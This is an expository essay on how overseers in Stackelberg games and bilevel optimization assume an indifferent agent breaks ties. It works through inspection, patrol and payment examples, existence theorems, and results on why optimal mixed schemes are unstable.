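# Pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about how an indifferent agent chooses, in the design of incentives and oversight

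## The overseer moves first, and the agent may be indifferent

In a Stackelberg game, one party commits to a course of action, and a second party sees the commitment and then does whatever serves it best. The model fits a regulator who announces rules, an employer who sets pay, a security service that plans patrols, or a developer who supervises an AI system. The first party is the overseer and the second is the agent, also called leader and follower, or principal and agent, in the literature. The scheme is whatever the overseer commits to, such as an inspection probability, a payment rule or a set of odds.

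To choose a scheme, the overseer has to predict how the agent will respond. This is often easy because one action is best for the agent. But sometimes two or more actions are tied for best, so the agent's interests don't determine which one it will choose. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe a policy that comes close to this. Farmers overuse fertiliser to raise their yields, which pollutes land and water, so the government pays them to stay within a set range. With the payment, they earn the same net profit without the overuse. If the two profits are exactly equal, a farmer has no financial reason to prefer either choice, and the government has to make an assumption about which one the farmer will choose. The two standard assumptions are that the agent does what is best for the overseer and that it does what is worst.

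### Commitment and mixed schemes

Commitment is a strong assumption. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) explains that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees what the leader has committed to before moving. His example is a game in which each side has two actions, with payoffs that fit a story about a van.

Each morning a manager sends a van to the north or south gate of a site, and a worker waits at one of the gates for a lift. The worker gets 1 if the van comes to his gate and 0 otherwise. The north route saves the manager 1, and she gains 2 whenever the worker waits at the south gate, where he can sign for parcels.

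| | Worker waits north | Worker waits south |
|---|---|---|
| Van goes north | manager 1, worker 1 | manager 3, worker 0 |
| Van goes south | manager 0, worker 0 | manager 2, worker 1 |

Wherever the worker waits, the manager gets 1 more by choosing the north route. If she cannot commit to a route, the worker expects her to choose north, so he waits at the north gate and each of them gets 1. If she can bind herself to the south route, say by a contract with the driver, he waits at the south gate and she gets 2. A promise to send the van south would not work, because the worker knows she would still gain 1 by breaking it.

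She can do better still with a mixed scheme, in which she commits to odds. A device sends the van south with probability *s*. The manager publishes *s*, and the worker picks a gate knowing the odds but not the day's draw. Both parties now care about expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The worker expects *s* at the south gate and 1 − *s* at the north gate. When *s* is above one half, he waits at the south gate, and the manager expects 3(1 − *s*) + 2*s* = 3 − *s*. She gets 2.49 at *s* = 0.51 and 2.499 at *s* = 0.501. Conitzer notes that she can obtain 2.5 in the limit, as *s* falls toward one half.

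Randomising helps the manager only if the worker doesn't know the result of the draw. If she told him the route before he chose a gate, he would always go to the right one. She would get 1 on north days and 2 on south days, so randomising would never bring her more than the plain south route does.

When *s* is exactly 0.5, the worker expects 0.5 at either gate, so he is indifferent between them. The manager would much rather he wait at the south gate, since she expects 2.5 if he does and only 0.5 if he waits at the north gate.

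### Two assumptions about a tie

Some notation makes the choice precise. Let X be the set of schemes open to the overseer and A the set of the agent's actions. Let U(x, a) be the overseer's expected payoff when the scheme is x and the agent replies with a, and let V(x, a) be the agent's. The best-reply set at x holds every action that gives the agent its highest expected payoff under that scheme:

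B(x) = { a in A : V(x, a) ≥ V(x, a′) for every a′ in A }

In the van game, the best-reply set contains only "south" when *s* is above one half, only "north" when *s* is below one half, and both actions when *s* equals one half. A tie is a scheme whose best-reply set contains more than one action.

Under the optimistic assumption, the agent in a tie takes the action in B(x) that is best for the overseer. Under the pessimistic assumption, it takes the action in B(x) that is worst for the overseer. Each assumption yields a value, which is the most the overseer can get or come arbitrarily close to getting. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, define the optimistic value H and the pessimistic value L as follows, in slightly different notation:

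H = max over x in X of [ max over a in B(x) of U(x, a) ]

L = sup over x in X of [ min over a in B(x) of U(x, a) ]

The inner operation picks the agent's reply to a given scheme, and the outer one picks the scheme. "Sup" is short for supremum, the least upper bound of the available payoffs. It is needed because the overseer can sometimes get arbitrarily close to L even though no scheme reaches it. L is never above H because, among the agent's best replies to any scheme, the one worst for the overseer gives the overseer no more than the one best for the overseer.

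Bulinski and colleagues let the agent randomise as well, but this changes neither value. If the agent mixes replies that are equally good for it, the overseer's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from those replies, so it cannot be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst.

Under the pessimistic assumption, the agent still maximises its own payoff and goes against the overseer only when choosing among equally good actions. This is milder than the assumption made by what Conitzer calls an extremely conservative player, who supposes that the other side will pick whatever hurts her most out of everything it could do. A manager who reasoned that way would fear that the worker would wait at the north gate whatever the odds, so she would send the van north every day for a guaranteed payoff of 1. The pessimistic manager can do much better, because she trusts the worker to wait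 at the south gate whenever the odds there are even slightly better for him.

How the agent breaks ties makes no difference in a zero-sum game. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the agent's best replies are the actions that give the overseer its lowest payoff. The assumption about ties matters when the agent's interests differ from the overseer's without being their exact opposite, as with the worker, who wants a lift and does not care about parcels.

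### The same pair in bilevel optimization

In mathematical optimization, this structure is called a bilevel problem, because one optimization problem has another among its constraints. The overseer's problem is the upper level and the agent's is the lower level. By convention, both parties minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs. If C(x, a) is the overseer's cost, the optimistic problem is to choose x to minimise the smallest value of C(x, a) over all a in B(x), and the pessimistic problem is to choose x to minimise the largest.

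Without a rule for ties, the problem is not well defined. Salas (2024) gives a small example in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. The leader picks a number x to minimise |x| + y, and the follower then picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. If x is negative the follower picks 0, and if x is positive the follower picks 1. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent between all values of y, so |x| + y could be anything from 0 to 1, and the leader does not yet have a function to minimise. Pujara and Sinha mark the same gap by printing "min" in quotation marks until they have said how the follower chooses.

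The optimistic rule closes the gap by making the reply a second decision variable for the leader, who may choose any y that is optimal for the follower. This is mathematically convenient but can obscure what the overseer is assuming. Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, allow the rule to mean either that the leader believes the follower will pick the reply the leader prefers, or that the leader can make it do so. An employer who can tell an indifferent worker which gate to use has that power, but an airport security service facing an indifferent attacker can only believe that the attacker will choose as the service prefers.

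Salas mentions that a bilevel problem can also be read as the leader's problem alone, with the lower level as the leader's model of the follower. The tie rule is then part of that model, so an overseer can adopt the pessimistic rule to get a guarantee without assuming that the agent has any ill will.

The vocabularies line up like this:

| Where the term is used | Tie goes the overseer's way | Tie goes against the overseer |
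|---|---|---|
| Game theory | strong Stackelberg equilibrium | weak Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Bilevel optimization | optimistic problem | pessimistic problem |
| Plain description | favourable tie-breaking | unfavourable tie-breaking |
| Character of the agent | cooperative | adversarial |
| Overseer's value | Highest Leader Payoff (H) | Lowest Leader Payoff (L) |

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium can depend on the agent breaking a tie in the overseer's favor, so the name is misleading, since "strong" suggests robustness. Kroer, in lecture notes at Columbia University, describes it as by far the most popular version in practice.

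### Where the distinction came from

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg did not need a tie rule in his 1934 model, in which two firms make the same good and one sets its output first. In the simple version that Salas works through, the price falls linearly as total output rises, and the second firm's profit has a single peak for any output of the first, so the second firm always has a unique best reply. Compared with the case where both firms choose at once, the leader produces 50% more and its profit rises by an eighth, while the follower's profit falls by seven sixteenths.

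Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, later extended the concept to a follower with more than one "rational" response. His generalized strategy guarantees an upper limit on the leader's losses, whichever of those responses the follower picks. This is the pessimistic assumption under another name. Caruso and colleagues credit Leitmann with introducing the pessimistic problem, but their survey also lists a 1973 paper by Molodtsov and Fedorov among the first investigations of how to approximate it.

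The words "weak" and "strong" came later still. Caruso and colleagues trace them to *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (Breton, Alj and Haurie, 1988), which studies dynamic games, where play unfolds over time. A working paper version, *Sequential Stackelberg E-Equilibria in Two-Person Games*, had circulated since December 1985.

Pierre Loridan and Jacqueline Morgan contributed methods more than terms. From the mid-1980s they studied what happens when one replaces a Stackelberg game with a sequence of slightly altered games. They began with agents whose best reply is unique and then turned to pessimistic problems, where approximation proved most necessary. (Morgan is also a co-author of the survey that tells this history.)

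### Value, scheme and existence

An overseer who has settled on one of the two assumptions can still ask how high a payoff it can reach or approach (the value, H or L), which scheme to announce, and whether any scheme attains the value. Results about one of these questions are often mistaken for results about another. Caruso and colleagues define the value as a bound on what the leader can achieve and a solution as an action that attains that bound. Under the pessimistic assumption, a game can have a value but no solution.

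Sometimes the two assumptions lead to different schemes as well as different values. In one of the survey's examples, the leader chooses between T and B, and the follower is indifferent among all outcomes. The leader loses 2 or 3 under T, depending on the follower's reply, and 1 or 4 under B. An optimist picks B and expects to lose 1, but loses 4 if wrong about the follower. A pessimist picks T, which limits the loss to 3.

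In a second example from the survey, the leader's scheme is a number x from −2 to 2. The follower picks y from −1 to 1, and the leader receives x + y. The follower is indifferent as long as x lies between −7/4 and 7/4. Above 7/4 it strictly prefers y = −1, the worst reply for the leader. The optimist chooses 7/4, the highest x at which the follower might still choose y = 1, and hopes for 11/4. The pessimist expects y = −1 there, so she chooses 2 and collects 1. The payoffs they anticipate differ by 7/4, even though their schemes differ by only 1/4. If the follower chooses y = −1 at 7/4, the optimist gets 3/4, which is 1/4 less than the pessimist's guaranteed payoff.

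In the van game, H and L are both 2.5, but the optimistic and pessimistic schemes differ. The manager attains H by publishing odds of exactly one half. With odds slightly above one half, she can get as close to 2.5 as she likes, whatever the worker does in a tie. The optimistic scheme could leave her with only 0.5 if the worker breaks the tie against her. Bulinski and colleagues make the general point that when H equals L, the overseer knows that caution need not lower the attainable payoff, but not that the scheme that attains H is safe to announce.

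## Why the best scheme often leaves the agent indifferent

In the van game, the manager did best at the odds that left the worker indifferent about which gate he used. The same thing happens in many games where the overseer gains by randomising. Steering the agent takes inspections or days on the more expensive route, so the overseer wants to do the least that could be enough, and that amount leaves the agent exactly indifferent.

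### An inspection game

The game theorists Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, who worked out a general theory of commitment to mixed strategies, use an example with an inspector and an inspectee. The inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the inspectee chooses whether to comply with a rule or cheat.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | inspector 0, inspectee 0 | inspector −10, inspectee 1 |
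| Inspection | inspector −1, inspectee 0 | inspector −6, inspectee −9 |

The inspector loses 1 if she inspects and finds nothing. Cheating hurts her even when she catches it, because the regime is meant to prevent it.

Suppose first that she cannot commit. If the inspectee were sure to comply, she would not inspect, and then he would cheat. If he were sure to cheat, she would inspect, since −6 is better than −10, and then he would comply. So both must randomise, and each must use odds that leave the other indifferent, because a party with a strict preference would always choose the preferred action. Let *p* be the probability of inspection. Cheating brings the inspectee (1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p* and compliance brings him 0, so he is indifferent at *p* = 1/10. Let *q* be the probability of cheating. The inspector expects −10*q* if she does not inspect and −(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = −1 − 5*q* if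 she does. These are equal at *q* = 1/5, and she gets −2.

Now suppose the inspector publishes *p* and commits to it. If *p* is below 1/10, the inspectee cheats and she gets −10 + 4*p*, which is worse than −9.6. If *p* is above 1/10, he complies and she gets −*p*. She therefore wants the lowest *p* at which he still complies. At exactly 1/10 he is indifferent. Under the optimistic assumption he complies, so she chooses 1/10 and gets −0.1. If he cheats instead, she gets −9.6.

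The inspection rate is 1/10 with or without commitment, so the inspector's whole improvement from −2 to −0.1 comes from the inspectee changing his behaviour. Without commitment he has to cheat one time in five, since otherwise she would have no reason to inspect. Commitment removes that requirement but gives him no reason to stop, because he still expects 0 whether or not he cheats. If he goes on cheating with probability *q* at the published rate of 1/10, she gets −0.1 − 9.5*q*. At *q* = 1/5 this is −2, the same as without commitment. If she had published 11% instead, he would have expected −0.1 from cheating, so he would have stopped and she would have received −0.11.

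### Why the best scheme sits at a corner

Let R(*a*) be the set of schemes at which the agent's action *a* is a best reply. If the overseer plays her action *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, each party's expected payoff from the reply *a* is a sum of its payoffs in the table, weighted by the *x*ᵢ. R(*a*) is therefore defined by linear inequalities, which require that *a* do at least as well for the agent as each alternative and that no probability be negative. So R(*a*) has flat sides and a finite number of corners.

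As long as the agent replies with *a*, the overseer's payoff is also linear in the probabilities. A linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may do equally well. So the overseer can find her best scheme under the optimistic assumption by checking the corners of R(*a*) for every *a*. In the inspection game, cheating is a best reply for *p* from 0 to 1/10 and compliance is a best reply for *p* from 1/10 to 1, so she has four cases to check.

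| Inspection probability | Reply | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cheats | −10 |
| 1/10 | cheats | −9.6 |
| 1/10 | complies | −0.1 |
| 1 | complies | −1 |

The inspector's best scheme, 1/10, is a corner of both regions, so it appears in the table twice, with payoffs 9.5 apart.

Counting the inequalities shows that a mixed corner always involves a tie. If the overseer has *n* actions, she can choose *n* − 1 of their probabilities freely, because they must add up to one. A corner therefore requires *n* − 1 independent inequalities to hold with equality. A scheme that mixes *k* actions gives the other *n* − *k* a probability of zero, which supplies *n* − *k* of the equalities. The remaining *k* − 1 must come from the agent's comparisons, and each makes another action as good for the agent as *a*. The agent therefore has at least *k* tied replies, including *a*.

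When the agent has more than two actions, the way he breaks a tie can matter a great deal. Suppose one guard watches a shed, an office or a vault, and an intruder who knows the probability of each picks one building to break into. The intruder gets 1 if the guard is elsewhere and 0 otherwise, so he goes wherever the guard is least likely to be. The owner loses 1 from a successful break-in at the shed, 2 at the office and 9 at the vault. She therefore wants him to choose the shed, and wants to guard it as heavily as she can without driving him to another building. This means guarding each building with probability 1/3, which leaves him indifferent among all three. Her expected loss is 2/3 if he picks the shed and 6 if he picks the vault. If she instead guards the shed with probability 0.32 and each of the others with probability 0.34, he strictly prefers the shed, and her expected loss is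 0.68.

A corner can also be a pure scheme, one without randomising, and then the agent need not be indifferent. Suppose the inspector gained 1 from inspecting a compliant inspectee instead of losing 1, perhaps because she learns something useful. Once he complies, she would want to inspect every time, and he would then lose 9 by cheating.

### Subgame perfection as a defence of optimism

The inspector who announces an inspection probability of exactly 1/10 relies on the inspectee to comply when he gains nothing by it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, based his solution on the inspector's ability to announce her probability in advance. The inspectee has already promised to comply, so he cannot openly threaten to break his word. Maschler postulated that an indifferent inspectee does what is better for the inspector. He added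 that if the inspectee does not, the inspector can still get arbitrarily close to the same payoff by inspecting slightly more often.

Maschler's inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods. The analysis of such games relies more heavily on the postulate, because a tie can arise in every period in which she randomises. In a simple case, there are two periods, one inspection and an inspectee who will cheat at most once. He gains 1 if he cheats undetected and loses 9 if caught. If he complies in the first period and she inspects then, he can safely cheat in the second. If she doesn't inspect in the first period, she is sure to inspect in the second, so he complies. Compliance in the first period is therefore worth *p* to him, where *p* is the probability that she inspects then, and cheating is worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/11. If the inspector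 loses 1 from undetected cheating and 1/2 from cheating that she catches, then at that tie her expected loss is about 0.09 if he waits and about 0.95 if he cheats at once.

A quarter of a century later, Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir (1991), in *Inspector Leadership with Incomplete Information*, replaced the postulate with a derivation based on subgame perfection, a standard refinement of equilibrium. In a commitment game, an agent's strategy specifies a reply to every scheme the overseer might announce. Subgame perfection requires each reply to be a best reply, even to schemes the overseer never announces. This rules out empty threats, such as a vow to cheat even under constant inspection. It doesn't directly rule out cheating when the agent is indifferent, because cheating is then a best reply.

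The ultimatum game shows how the derivation gets past this. A proposer offers a responder some share of one pound. If the responder accepts, they divide the money accordingly, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer and is indifferent to an offer of zero. Suppose he plans to refuse zero with some probability *r*. The proposer then expects 1 − *r* from offering nothing, and she can do better by offering any amount smaller than *r*. But whatever positive amount she offers, half of it would serve her better still. She has no best offer, so this plan cannot be part of any equilibrium. The only plan that can is to accept zero for certain, and the only subgame-perfect outcome is that she offers nothing and he accepts. (People often refuse small positive offers too, but that is a different difficulty for the model.)

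The same reasoning applies to the inspector. Suppose the inspectee would cheat with positive probability at an inspection rate of exactly 1/10, where he is indifferent. The inspector would then prefer a rate slightly above 1/10, but for any such rate she would prefer a lower one that is still above 1/10. She has no best rate, so there is no equilibrium in which he would cheat at 1/10. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, therefore, the inspector publishes a rate of 1/10 and the inspectee complies.

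The argument carries over to inspections that can go wrong. In Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, the inspector announces a statistical test that sometimes raises a false alarm, an arrangement that they report several international safeguards systems use. The inspectee loses *b* if the test catches a violation, gains *d* if it misses one and loses *f* if it accuses him falsely. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability that the test misses a violation. When the payoffs do not depend on timing, the inspector's equilibrium test satisfies

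−*b* + (*b* + *d*)β + *f*α = 0

which is the condition for the inspectee to be exactly indifferent between violating and behaving legally. With *b* = 9, *d* = 1 and *f* = 1, the test must catch a violation with probability (1 + α)/10. If there are no false alarms this is the familiar 1/10, and a false-alarm rate of 5% raises it to 10.5%, because false accusations make honesty less rewarding. In their general characterisation, Avenhaus and Okada leave open what the inspectee does in a tie, and they remark that in the special cases they go on to solve, this is just the case that matters. In the equilibrium they then describe, he behaves legally.

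### What the defence establishes

The derivation is valid, but it relies on the existence of an equilibrium to show that the inspectee complies at 1/10. If he didn't, the inspector's problem would have no solution. That gives a theorist a reason to write compliance into the model, but it is hard to see how it could give the inspectee a reason to comply. He expects the same payoff either way, and it doesn't matter to him whether her problem has a solution.

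In *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, Simon and Zame (1990) study games in which payoffs jump because the underlying problem leaves something undetermined. They treat the rule that settles the matter as part of the solution instead of part of the model's description, so a solution is a rule together with strategies that are best replies under it. On this view, the analyst solves for whether an indifferent inspectee complies, along with the inspection rate, and the result is not a finding about how inspectees behave.

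The derivation also works only if schemes can vary continuously. Suppose the inspector can set her rate only in whole percentage points, and the inspectee plans to cheat at 10% and comply from 11% upwards. Her best scheme is then 11%, which gives her −0.11. His plan is a best reply at every rate, so this is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though he breaks the tie at 10% against her. There is still an equilibrium in which he complies at 10%, but subgame perfection no longer singles it out. Likewise, if a pound can be divided only into whole pennies, the responder may refuse an offer of zero and receive a penny. Real inspection rates, budgets and payments all come in steps, so it would be odd for a prediction about behaviour to depend on their varying continuously.

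The argument does support a more modest reading, in which "complies at 1/10" is shorthand for "complies at any rate slightly above 1/10". The inspector can get as close to −0.1 as she likes without relying on anyone's goodwill, provided that a small change in her scheme makes compliance strictly better for the agent. (No such change exists where the agent is indifferent whatever the overseer does.) But on this reading, she should announce a rate slightly above the equilibrium rate of 1/10, because the argument depends on that small increase.

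### Pure or unstable

Bulinski and colleagues prove that harmful ties of this kind are the normal case whenever the best scheme is mixed, not a peculiarity of textbook games with round numbers. They call a solution under the optimistic assumption unstable if, at the overseer's chosen scheme, the agent has another best reply that gives the overseer strictly less. The gap is the difference between the payoff she hopes for and the worst she could get from an agent who still chooses optimally. It is 9.5 in the inspection game and 16/3 in the guard example.

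Their main theorem applies to any fixed payoffs for the agent and to overseer payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the overseer has a single best scheme, which is either pure or both mixed and unstable.

In the example that Bulinski and colleagues work through, the agent has the same payoffs as the worker in the van game. He gets 1 if he matches the overseer's choice and 0 if he does not. The overseer's payoffs are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. The only possible best schemes are the two pure ones and the even mixture. At the even mixture, the agent is indifferent between his two replies, which give the overseer (*a* + *c*)/2 and (*b* + *d*)/2, so his choice doesn't affect the overseer's payoff only if *a* + *c* equals *b* + *d*. For the van manager, the sums are 1 and 5, which is why her payoff was either 0.5 or 2.5.

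The general proof has the same structure. The corners of the regions R(*a*) depend only on the agent's payoffs, so they form a finite list that is fixed before the overseer's payoffs are drawn. Two corners can tie for best only if certain weighted sums of random numbers are exactly equal, which happens with probability zero, so the best scheme is unique. If that scheme is mixed, the overseer can shift her odds slightly in some direction or in the opposite one. If the same reply stayed optimal for the agent after either shift, the overseer's payoff would rise in one direction or stay the same in both, and her scheme would not be the unique best. So at least two replies must be tied for the agent at the best scheme. The overseer's payoffs from these replies are again weighted sums of separate random numbers, which are equal with probability zero, so one of the tied replies is worse for her.

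The theorem doesn't establish how often the best scheme is mixed. For the agent in this example, if *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are independent draws from the same uniform distribution, the even mixture is best with probability 19/48, or about 40%.

The theorem also allows a pure scheme to be unstable, because the agent's fixed payoffs may contain ties of their own. This happens naturally with agents who only want an outcome that is good enough. Consider this game:

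| | Agent replies left | Agent replies right |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer plays top | overseer 0, agent 1 | overseer 4, agent 0 |
| Overseer plays bottom | overseer 1, agent 1 | overseer 2, agent 2 |

An agent who maximises his payoff is indifferent when the overseer plays each row half the time, and under the optimistic assumption he replies right and she gets 3. Now suppose he is satisfied by any payoff of at least 1 and cares only about the probability of being satisfied. Left always satisfies him, but right does so only if she plays bottom. If she plays top with any probability, he replies left, so her best scheme is always to play bottom. Both replies then satisfy him, and she gets 2 or 1 depending on which he picks. Games of this form refute a conjecture, which Bulinski and colleagues took from earlier work, that an overseer never does worse against an easily satisfied agent when ties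 are broken in her favour.

This possibility disappears if the agent's payoffs are also random. Two of his replies to a pure scheme tie only if two independently drawn numbers are equal, so with probability one he has a single best reply to every pure scheme. This gives a second theorem, that with probability one the best scheme is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

An unstable scheme would matter little if the gap were usually tiny, but a third theorem limits how often that can happen. Suppose the agent's payoffs are again fixed and each of the overseer's payoffs is drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*. The probability that the best scheme is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ is then no more than a constant times Δ/*W*, where the constant depends only on how many actions each side has. This is because every mixture of *N* actions gives at least one of them a weight of 1/*N* or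 more. With all the other payoffs held fixed, the gap can be that small only if the payoff attached to that action falls within an interval of length at most 2*N*Δ, out of a range of length 2*W*. The probability is therefore at most *N*Δ/*W* for one corner and one pair of replies, and adding up over all corners and pairs gives the bound. The van worker's payoffs produce one mixed corner and one pair, so the bound is 2Δ/*W*. If payoffs range from −10 to 10, a mixed best scheme with a gap of 0.1 or less occurs at most 2% of the time.

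This does not mean that a large gap is likely, since the best scheme may well be pure. It is also weaker in large games, where the number of corners can grow very quickly and the constant can grow with it.

Some real games have coincidences in their payoffs that randomly drawn payoffs would not. In a zero-sum game, for example, the best scheme is often mixed and yet stable, because ties make no difference to the overseer. If the owner of the three buildings lost 1 wherever the intruder got in, she could guard each with probability one third and not care which he chose. The theorem matters only to an overseer whose losses differ across the agent's tied replies, like the owner with a vault.

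Because H and L are equal in generic games, the overseer can usually move off the tie and lose almost nothing, but Bulinski and colleagues warn against moving too little. Very close to the tie, an agent who makes a slight mistake, or who will accept a slightly lower payoff to hurt the overseer, can still choose the reply that makes her lose the whole gap.

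## Whether a best scheme exists when ties go against the overseer

A pessimistic inspector expects the inspectee to cheat when he is indifferent, which happens at an inspection probability of 1/10. If she publishes a probability *p*, her payoff is therefore −10 + 4*p* when *p* ≤ 1/10 and −*p* when *p* > 1/10. As *p* falls toward 1/10, her payoff rises toward −0.1, which is the supremum and therefore the pessimistic value L. No probability attains this value, because her payoff drops to −9.6 at 1/10 itself, so she has no best scheme.

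Some problems lack a best answer only because the endpoint is excluded. For example, there is no largest number below 1, but there is a largest number that is at most 1. Adding the endpoint doesn't solve the inspector's problem, because 10% is already one of her options. If she chooses it, the inspectee may act against her interests.

### Why an optimist has a best scheme

A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. When a scheme consists of finitely many numbers, such as probabilities, the set of schemes is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. The inspection rates from 0 to 1 form a compact set, but the inspector's payoff isn't continuous under either assumption. As *p* rises toward 1/10, the optimist's payoff climbs toward −9.6, then jumps to −0.1 at 1/10.

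This jump does the optimist no harm, for a general reason. In a sequence of schemes whose optimistic payoffs approach H, each scheme can be paired with the reply the overseer hopes for. If schemes and replies both come from compact sets, a subsequence of these pairs converges to a scheme *x* and a reply *a*. Each reply in the sequence gives the agent at least as much as any alternative, and continuous payoffs preserve that inequality in the limit, so *a* is a best reply to *x*. Together *x* and *a* give the overseer H, and the optimist can assume that the agent will choose *a*.

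Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games*, use this argument for a leader with several followers, where a "reply" is an equilibrium among the followers. They show that the pessimist, too, can always find a scheme and a best reply to it that together give the overseer exactly L. In the inspection game, these are a 10% rate and compliance. But the agent may have other best replies to that scheme, and the pessimist has to assume the worst of them, which at a 10% rate is cheating.

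The optimist's guarantee has conditions too. Suppose a manager can spend any amount from 0 to 1 on locking a supply cupboard. Any positive amount keeps the worker out, and if she spends nothing he takes goods worth 1. She wants to spend as little as possible without spending nothing, so she has no best scheme. The worker is never indifferent, so optimism about ties can't help her. The problem is that his options change abruptly when her spending reaches zero. Salas describes the requirement that rules this out as the most demanding one in his existence theorem for optimistic problems. It holds automatically when the agent has the same actions available under every scheme, as the inspectee does. (Compactness can fail as well, for instance when an overseer who inspects at random can promise unlimited payments.)

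### How a tie breaks the existence theorem

The agent's best-reply set is upper semicontinuous at a scheme if small enough changes to the scheme never introduce a reply far from those already in the set. It is lower semicontinuous if small enough changes never remove a reply without leaving another close to it. When the agent has finitely many actions, upper semicontinuity means that small enough changes add no best replies, and lower semicontinuity means that they remove none.

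Salas illustrates the difference between upper and lower semicontinuity with two sets that depend on a number *t* between 0 and 1. The first contains only 0 when *t* is below 1 and is the whole interval from 0 to 1 when *t* = 1, so it is upper but not lower semicontinuous at *t* = 1. The second is the whole interval when *t* is below 1 and contains only 0 when *t* = 1, so it is lower but not upper semicontinuous there.

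The agent's set of best replies tends to expand suddenly at a tie. At an inspection rate of 10%, the set contains both compliance and cheating, but at 10.01% it contains only compliance, and at 9.99% only cheating. It is therefore upper semicontinuous at 10%, as it must be when payoffs are continuous and the agent's options are fixed, but not lower semicontinuous.

The standard existence theorem for pessimistic problems assumes the missing property, lower semicontinuity. Under this theorem, some scheme attains L if the sets of schemes and actions are compact, both parties' payoffs are continuous, and the best-reply set is nonempty and lower semicontinuous at every scheme. Pujara and Sinha state a version of this theorem and its optimistic counterpart, which replaces lower semicontinuity with a technical condition on the constraints.

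Lower semicontinuity prevents the pessimistic payoff from dropping at the limit of a sequence of schemes. Suppose a sequence of schemes approaches *x* while their pessimistic payoffs approach L, and let *a* be the best reply to *x* that is worst for the overseer. By lower semicontinuity, the agent has best replies close to *a* at the schemes close to *x*. The pessimistic payoff at each of those schemes is the lowest the overseer gets from any best reply, so it can't exceed the payoff from the reply close to *a*, which approaches U(*x*, *a*). So U(*x*, *a*) is at least L, and *x* attains L. In the inspection game this step fails because cheating isn't a best reply at inspection rates of 10.1% and 10.01%, so the pessimistic payoffs at those rates don't include its effect.

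The condition is restrictive when the agent has finitely many actions and the overseer can move gradually from any scheme to any other. If small changes to a scheme never add or remove best replies, every scheme must have the same best replies. The theorem then covers only cases where the choice of scheme doesn't affect what the agent is willing to do, so inspection would have little purpose.

The condition is more useful when the agent's actions vary continuously. Salas proves that a pessimistic solution exists in linear problems where the overseer limits what the agent can do without affecting how he ranks his options. For example, a contractor wants to work as many hours as his client allows and doesn't care how he divides them between two tasks. After paying him, the client gains 2 from each hour on one task and 1 from each hour on the other. She can allow any number of hours *x* up to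 12, at an administrative cost of *x*²/10.

The contractor is indifferent whenever the client allows him any hours at all, but his set of best replies, all the ways of dividing *x* hours between the tasks, changes smoothly with *x*. A pessimistic client expects him to spend every hour on the less valuable task, so she maximises *x* − *x*²/10, allows 5 hours and gets 2.5. An optimistic client maximises 2*x* − *x*²/10, allows 10 hours and expects 10. Each has a best scheme, though the schemes differ. A tie that is always present does not threaten the existence of a best scheme the way a tie at a single inspection rate does.

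Lower semicontinuity is also a stronger condition than a pessimist needs. Parra and Salas (2026), in *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations*, assume only that the leader's worst-case loss never jumps up at a limit. The best-reply set may then expand suddenly, as long as the added replies are no worse for the leader. Zero-sum games meet this weaker condition, so a pessimist has a best scheme in them.

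The results of Bulinski and colleagues show when a pessimist has a best scheme in generic games. In these games H equals L, and the optimist has a single best scheme. Any scheme that attained L would guarantee the overseer H, so it would have to be the optimist's best scheme. If that scheme is pure, the agent has only one best reply to it, and the pessimist can use it too. If it is mixed, one of the agent's tied replies gives the overseer less than H, so no scheme attains L. The same reasoning applies to the van worker. A pessimistic overseer whose payoffs are drawn uniformly at random therefore has no best scheme in the roughly 40% of cases where the optimist's is mixed.

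### A counterexample with one number on each side

A best scheme can fail to exist even without any randomising. In an example from Deepan and colleagues, the leader chooses a number *z* from 0 to 1, and the follower then chooses *x* from 0 to 1 to maximise *zx*. The leader wants to minimise *z* − *x*. Suppose *z* is the overseer's bonus budget and *x* is the agent's effort, which is no burden to him and earns him that fraction of the budget. The overseer loses the whole budget whatever the agent does, so her payoff is *x* − *z*.

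With any positive budget *z*, the agent makes full effort and the overseer gets 1 − *z*. With a budget of zero, the agent is indifferent among all levels of effort, so an optimist sets the budget at zero and expects 1. A pessimist gets 0.9 from a budget of 0.1 and 0.99 from a budget of 0.01, but a budget of zero gives her 0, which is no better than spending the maximum. L is 1, but no budget gives her that much.

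Each party chooses a single number from a compact interval, and the payoffs are very simple. Salas's theorem for linear problems doesn't apply, because the budget changes how much the agent gains from effort. A bonus is meant to change that gain, so the exception is important.

*A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri, 2026) cites a 1986 paper by Loridan and Morgan for the point that compact action sets, continuous payoffs and a single follower do not guarantee that a pessimistic solution exists.

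Deepan and colleagues prove that the followers' replies vary continuously around most games, in a topological sense of "most". If the scheme that a pessimist approaches leads to one of those games, it is a best scheme for her. The only exception in the bonus example is a budget of zero, and in the inspection game it is a rate of 10%. These exceptions still matter because they are the schemes that an overseer approaches when she tries to spend or inspect as little as she can.

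### Proceeding without a best scheme

An overseer can accept a scheme nearly as good as L, choose from a finite list of schemes, or keep the limiting scheme and change her assumption about the agent. In the inspection game, these options have the following results.

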